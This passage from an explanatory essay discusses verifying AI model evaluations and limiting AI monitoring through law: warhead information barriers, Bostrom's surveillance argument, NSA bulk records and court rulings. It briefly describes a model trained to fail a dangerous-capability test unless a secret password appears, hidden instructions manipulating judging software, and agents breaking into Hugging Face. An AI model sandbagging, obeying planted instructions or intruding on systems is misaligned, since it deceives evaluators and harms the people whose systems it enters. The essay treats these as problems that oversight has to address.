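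The draft lists several unsolved problems. Engineers don't yet know how to supply the room with power without creating a path for leaks, or how to block radio and power-line signals cheaply across a whole data centre. Instructions hidden in the text could manipulate the software that judges the samples. A faulty memory chip might also cause a mismatch, so the two sides need to agree on how to investigate before anyone alleges cheating.

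### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Arms inspectors have faced a similar problem. They can confirm that a container holds a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement could reveal how the warhead works. Engineers therefore built information barriers, which analyse the measurement inside a closed system and show the inspector only whether the object passed.

Cankaya describes two such devices. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect completely. TRIS uses custom hardware built for one logical operation on a compressed version of the radiation measurement. Both show that rivals can design a device to answer a sensitive question with a yes or no. But after three decades, the only electronics researchers have produced that both sides can trust are extremely simple chips. The newer data-centre designs try to avoid needing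 a chip that both sides trust.

A warhead is also much easier to test than an AI model. It stays the same from year to year, it can't recognise an inspection, and the inspector has only one question to answer. AI evaluators keep having to answer new questions, and their tests require complicated software running on some of the most complex chips ever made.

The precedent is most useful for narrow questions, such as whether the model on sale is the one that evaluators tested. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works. An enclave or a proof could later confirm that customers are getting the same version. This would prevent a developer from having one version tested and selling another, without revealing anything else about the model to evaluators.

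### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof can show that a stated computation ran on stated data, but not that this was the right thing to check. A developer could prove that a training run stayed below a legal compute threshold even if the resulting model was dangerous. It could also train a model to fail the virus test unless the prompt contained a secret password, then prove that the model scored 3 percent. Harack and colleagues are unsure whether automated checks would find such a password. They suggest running the developer's training method on a small scale with known data to estimate how capable the full model should be.

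Human reviewers are often better than cryptographic checks for catching a question that is wrong. A cryptographic proof could confirm the arithmetic behind the figures Anthropic redacted from METR's report, but METR's staff had to judge whether those figures measured the right thing. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. For a domestic regulator, this will often be cheaper and more informative than cryptography, if both sides can agree on someone to trust.

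Proofs also don't cover computers that nobody declared. Cankaya and colleagues leave hidden computers outside the scope of their design, and Harack and colleagues rely on satellites, intelligence agencies and records of chip sales to find them. Even inside a declared data centre, agents that use the internet are hard to check, because a verifier can't exactly repeat a visit to a website that has since changed, and data can enter and leave through the connection. Harack and colleagues say this problem may be impossible to solve. The gap is serious because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were using this kind of access.

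The evaluator may cheat as well. For example, a government could use a secret test to find out whether a rival's military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. Harack and colleagues suggest that neutral experts examine secret tests, or that both sides replace parts of a test with public equivalents and see whether the results are very different. They don't claim to have a complete answer, since whoever examines the tests would also have to be checked.

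For ordinary users, the concern is how long developers keep their conversations. Under the MIRI draft, these conversations never leave the developer's building and the verifier sees only hashes, but the developer has to keep the originals for as long as the verifier may ask for them. Cankaya also wants to be able to search old records again with better software. Both conflict with deleting ordinary conversations quickly. A 30-day limit on audits would protect users better, but it would let older violations escape.

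Software would also check sampled conversations for uses that an agreement forbids, such as helping with biological weapons. If a government adds criticism of its leaders to the list of forbidden uses, the same equipment can search for that too, and every proof will still be valid.

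## Limiting the monitor by law and independent oversight

Laws, courts and independent overseers have to limit what a government may search for and whom it may watch, because technical safeguards can't settle those questions. Some writers think technology could become so dangerous that a government should watch nearly everyone, and a designer who wants narrower limits needs to answer their argument.

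### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main example, physicists discover that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

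Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes greatly. He defines devastation as at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. In his view, three features of the present world make it vulnerable. States can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no body can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

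Bostrom then rules out the milder remedies for a weapon that anyone can make. Secrecy fails because other scientists will rediscover the idea. Governments can't confiscate materials that are in every home, and punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. The remaining option is to catch each attacker while they are preparing, which means watching everyone closely enough to notice the preparations.

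Bostrom illustrates this with an imagined "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. It carries cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers review anything suspicious and can send the police. At $140 per person a year, covering eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion annually. The system would take years to build, but warning of a black ball might come only hours or days ahead, so a government might have to build the system beforehand and leave it mostly unused.

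He regards the hypothesis as an open question, and his argument gives one reason for surveillance but doesn't settle whether it would be desirable overall. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make everyone else bland and guarded, and that even an unused system would make oppression more likely. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as requiring background checks in some biological laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order.

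### Replies to Bostrom

AI does not yet meet Bostrom's conditions. New dangerous capabilities usually appear first at a few known companies, and someone who downloads a capable model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to make a biological weapon. His argument would apply much more strongly if a private model and common household goods were enough.

Much also depends on how many people would use such a weapon. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would, which is over 8,000 people worldwide. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If the true figure were one in 100 million, that would be about 80 people worldwide.

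If 8,000 attackers could each destroy a different city, a monitor that stopped 99.9 percent of them would save 7,992 cities and fail to save eight, so imperfect surveillance would be well worth having. But if any one attacker could destroy everything, even that monitor would almost certainly fail. Because attackers are rare, monitoring would also produce false alarms, as it does when a company filters chats. Bostrom suggests that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners for 8,000 plotters.

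Surveillance may also increase the number of attackers. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarian repression radicalises people and that expanded surveillance could do the same. The effect is named after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. The example is fictional, so it doesn't show how common such radicalisation is. A system that stopped 99 percent of attackers would do more harm than good only if it increased their number more than a hundredfold, but a less effective system could do so with a much smaller increase.

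The risk of tyranny is a more serious objection. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, another forum post, stresses this risk but concedes that Bostrom does not claim to have settled the question. Voters and courts can correct ordinary abuses of power, but a government that sees everything can find its opponents before they organise. Since both a catastrophe and a tyranny could be permanent, surveillance isn't automatically the cautious choice.

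Another approach is to make society harder to damage. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. Kapoor and Narayanan explain the idea further in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. When computer worms began causing billions of dollars in damage, defenders responded with better software, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws, without having to restrict access to computers. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend improving the screening of orders for genetic material and tracking access to dangerous materials.

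They also warn that emergency powers tend to grow. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, and later had to loosen the restrictions. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

Resilience would do little against Bostrom's imaginary bomb, because no city can be rebuilt at short notice to withstand a nuclear explosion. It is much more promising against hacking, because defenders can repair the flaws that an AI model finds. But resilience also depends on some monitoring, since a hospital can prepare for a new kind of attack only if someone tells it what to expect. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to build early warning systems and pass information quickly to people who can use it.

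### What bulk telephone records achieved

The United States has tried collecting data on nearly everyone to find a few dangerous people. From late 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) gathered telephone records in bulk, including the numbers, date and length of each call but not what anyone said. The public learned about the programme in June 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked classified documents.

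The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), an independent federal agency with access to classified material, then examined the programme. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Mostly, the records either supplied extra leads on people already under suspicion, largely duplicating the FBI's own work, or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection.

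Under the NSA's rules, an analyst could search for a phone number only after one of 22 designated officials found a reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve contacts up to three steps away from that number. If every number had 100 different contacts, the third step would reach about a million numbers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board wanted to stop at the second step, which would reach about 10,000.

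The board saw no evidence of bad faith in the NSA's violations of the rules, which it attributed to the programme's complexity and huge scale. But it concluded that the harm to privacy and free association outweighed the modest benefits. In *Statement of David Medine* (2014), the board's chairman recommended ending the programme, deleting the records and looking for the least intrusive alternative. Two of the five members disagreed with parts of the analysis. They thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable, according to excerpts published by Just Security.

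Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with one that left the bulk records with the telephone companies. The board later found that only two of 15 intelligence reports based on the new programme had given the FBI unique information, as Setzer (2020) reported in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail Records Program*. One report led the FBI to vet a person and take no further action, and the other led to an investigation.

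This is good evidence that collecting more data need not produce more warnings. It does not show that scanning AI conversations would be equally useless, since a conversation can reveal a plan that phone records can't. But an agency that wants to scan them should have to show results first, because the NSA's supporters also expected its data collection to be valuable.

### Reading less after Snowden

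Surveillance can also change the behaviour of people whom officials never contact. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for this effect in Wikipedia traffic. He took 48 terrorism-related topics from the keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, and compared monthly views of the matching articles before and after June 2013.

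*Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations*, a news story in The Standard, reported that views fell by nearly 30 percent. They fell further for the topics that survey respondents had rated most sensitive, according to Citizen Lab (2016), the research group where Penney was a fellow. Fear of surveillance would produce this pattern. Penney also found that the longer-term trend in views had changed, which suggests that the effect was not just a brief reaction to the news.

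Penney could not observe individual readers or ask them why they stayed away. News also affects interest in terrorism, and the Boston Marathon bombing took place in April 2013, so some of the later drop in readership may have been a return to normal. His comparisons between topics make a chilling effect more likely, but the 30 percent figure is not a precise measure of it.

The NSA had been collecting data for years before Snowden's disclosures, so any chilling effect came from people learning about the surveillance. A government could try to avoid this effect by keeping a scan secret, but then nobody outside the government could check whether the scan was lawful or useful, and a leak could cause more fear than an honest announcement. AI companies could measure the effect of a new policy by publishing only the total number of times users discuss sensitive subjects before and after it.

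### Inspecting companies under American law

The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and often requires officials to get a warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court applied an exception for "closely regulated" businesses to a Brooklyn junkyard where police had found stolen vehicles during an inspection. The government can inspect such businesses without a warrant if it has a substantial interest, the inspections are necessary to protect that interest, and the law limits when, where and what officials may inspect.

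In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to extend the exception for closely regulated industries to hotels. A city ordinance let police read a hotel's guest register on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and running a junkyard. Other businesses must normally have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker.

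AI developers have been subject to special laws for only a few years, so a court might well give them the same right as hotels to challenge a demand for documents before complying. A careful law would include that right, with an exception for emergencies. A challenge need not delay a warning much if the law requires the developer to preserve the evidence and a judge to rule within, say, three days.

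### Reading users' records

In the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to businesses such as banks and telephone companies. If that rule covered chatbots, officials could get conversations without a warrant unless another law stopped them.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the FBI had obtained 127 days of location records from a suspect's mobile phone companies, with an average of about 100 locations a day. The Supreme Court decided that officials generally need a warrant for such records, even though companies hold them, because they reveal so much about a person's life. The Court deliberately kept its decision narrow and did not mention chatbots. But a year of conversations about illness, money and marriage can be at least as revealing as a map of someone's movements, so a monitor should assume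 that it needs a warrant to read an identified person's chats.

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, which already scan chats for misuse. If a law ordered them to scan, a court could treat them as the government's agents and apply the amendment to every search. Congress was careful to avoid such an order in the law on child sexual abuse material, which requires companies to report what they find but not to look for it. An AI law can safely require developers to look for dangerous behaviour in their own models, but requiring them to look for it in users' conversations would be much harder to defend.

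### Compelled reports and free speech

Companies can also object that a reporting duty forces them to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. Courts are more likely to uphold a law that requires only purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation, because it probably compelled them to express opinions on controversial subjects.

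A monitor can therefore more easily defend questions about how much compute a developer used, which tests it ran and what its agents did in an incident than a demand for the developer's opinion on whether its model threatens civilisation.

A law that requires reports can raise constitutional problems even if the reports stay confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities privately give the state the names of their major donors. The state wanted the names to investigate fraud, but it rarely used them, and it had accidentally put nearly 2,000 confidential filings online. The ruling protected freedom of association, so it would matter more for a list of chatbot users than for a list of training runs.

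### Necessity and proportionality in Europe

When a measure interferes with a fundamental right, European courts ask whether it pursues a legitimate aim, can achieve that aim, and goes no further than strictly necessary. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the European Union's highest court applied this test to a law that made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years.

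The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the records could help, but it struck the law down because it covered people with no connection to crime, did not adequately limit who could see the data, and did not require a court or independent body to approve access. The law didn't cover the content of messages. A year later, the same court held that giving authorities general access to content violates the essence of the right to privacy, which leaves very little room for a government scan of all chats.

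The European position allows exceptions. In 2020, the court allowed governments to order general retention of communications records, though not content, during a serious threat to national security. The threat must be real and either present or foreseeable, the order must last only as long as strictly necessary, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. This partly answers Bostrom's point about timing, because a legislature can prepare the emergency procedure in advance without running the surveillance.

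### When data finds a second use

Under the purpose limitation rule in European data protection law, an organisation that collects personal data must state a specific purpose and may not later use the data in a way that is incompatible with that purpose.

Data collected for one purpose can quickly be put to another. In 2020, Singapore's government introduced TraceTogether, a system that recorded which people had been near one another, and said it would use the data only to trace COVID-19 infections. In January 2021, when more than three-quarters of residents had joined, the government disclosed that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. After public criticism, parliament limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime.

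Reusing monitoring data for a good purpose, such as solving a murder, is hard to resist. Once the data exists, each new use seems to add little intrusion and may help a real victim. A promise by the current minister not to reuse the data is weak protection, so the ban has to be in the law. The law should prevent prosecutors from using the data in unrelated cases and punish officials who share it.

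Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and Privacy International have mostly focused on governments that use AI to watch people. Their concerns apply directly to using AI to scan chats, but much less to a register of training runs, unless an agency later combines the register with data about customers.

### A checklist for two designs

The table shows how nine limits apply to two possible monitors. One is a confidential register in which frontier developers record large training runs, test results and serious incidents. The other is a government-ordered scan of every conversation with a chatbot.

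| Limit | Developer register | Scan of all user chats |
|---|---|---|
| Named purpose | Early warning of capability jumps and serious failures | "Dangerous use" could mean almost anything unless the law lists specific crimes |
| Narrow scope | A dozen or so companies | Hundreds of millions of people, nearly all harmless |
| Least intrusive source | Companies' own records, with no customer data | Fails, because totals and searches of suspicious accounts answer many of the same questions |
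| Deletion dates | For example, two years for routine filings | Immediate deletion of unflagged results, though software has already read the chats |
| Bar on reuse | Enforceable, because companies can detect some leaks and sue | Hard to enforce, because many agencies would want the data |
| Independent audit | An auditor could read every filing | An auditor could check only a sample |
| Public statistics | Filings, alarms, and actions that followed | Flags, referrals, and how many proved correct |
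| Redress | A company can challenge a demand before complying | Most people would never learn that the software had flagged them |
| Expiry unless renewed | The duty ends after, say, three years | The legal power can end, but the scanning software remains |

The register can meet all nine limits if they are written into law. Twelve companies filing every three months would produce 48 routine reports a year, few enough for one auditor to read. The scan fails at least two of the limits, those on scope and source, no matter how well the government runs it.

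A narrower search of chats might be defensible. If investigators learn that someone is using a chatbot to make a particular toxin, a judge could allow a company to search its chats for that toxin for 30 days, show officials only the strongest matches and delete the rest. Companies already have the software, so the government would not need to build its own system in advance. Keeping the definition of an emergency narrow would be difficult, so the judge should hear from someone who opposes the search.

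A secret court reapproved the NSA's programme about every ninety days after hearing only from the government. Former judges told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that hearing one side was fine for individual cases, but that opposing views would have helped them greatly when they ruled on whole programmes. The board proposed a panel of private lawyers with security clearances to argue for privacy. An AI monitor that relies on secret evidence could use the same arrangement.

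An expiry date on a monitoring law works better when the public can see statistics on the monitoring's results. Congress twice extended the law behind the NSA's programme while the public did not know that the government was using it to collect telephone records in bulk. In 2020, shortly after the board published the successor programme's poor results, Congress let its authority lapse. This time legislators and the public could see how little the programme had produced, although the NSA had already suspended it and a wider dispute about surveillance also delayed renewal.

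### Trade secrets, burden and capture

Developers object that a register would put several companies' secrets in one place, where a spy could steal them all. That risk is a good reason to keep weights, code and training methods out of the register. A monitor that needs such details can inspect them at the company and record only its conclusions.

The law should also state from the start who may see a filing. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe a company compensation for disclosing its trade secrets after promising to keep them confidential. The company had a much weaker claim to data it submitted after the law warned that officials might disclose it.

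The burden of filing depends mostly on a developer's size. If each quarterly filing took 300 hours at $150 an hour, the register would cost a developer $180,000 a year. That is negligible for a frontier developer but 9 percent of the budget of a laboratory that spends $2 million a year. Small developers could start with a short notice. Governments could also agree on a common form, so that companies don't have to describe the same incident differently for California, New York and Brussels.

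Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, is hard to prevent because the monitor will need people who understand frontier models, and many of them will have worked for a developer or hope to do so later. Large companies may also welcome complicated rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. If evaluators had a legal right of access, they wouldn't have to depend on a company's goodwill. A levy set by law could pay for the work without letting companies choose their auditors, and former officials could be required to wait a year or two before joining a company they had inspected.

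The overseer needs protection from the government too. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in its present form in 2007, but Medine told Congress that it did not become fully operational until May 2013, days before the first Snowden stories. In January 2025, President Trump removed three of its members, leaving it without a quorum. A law could suspend the monitor's most intrusive powers whenever its overseer has too few members to act, which would give a government that wants to keep those powers a reason to fill the seats.
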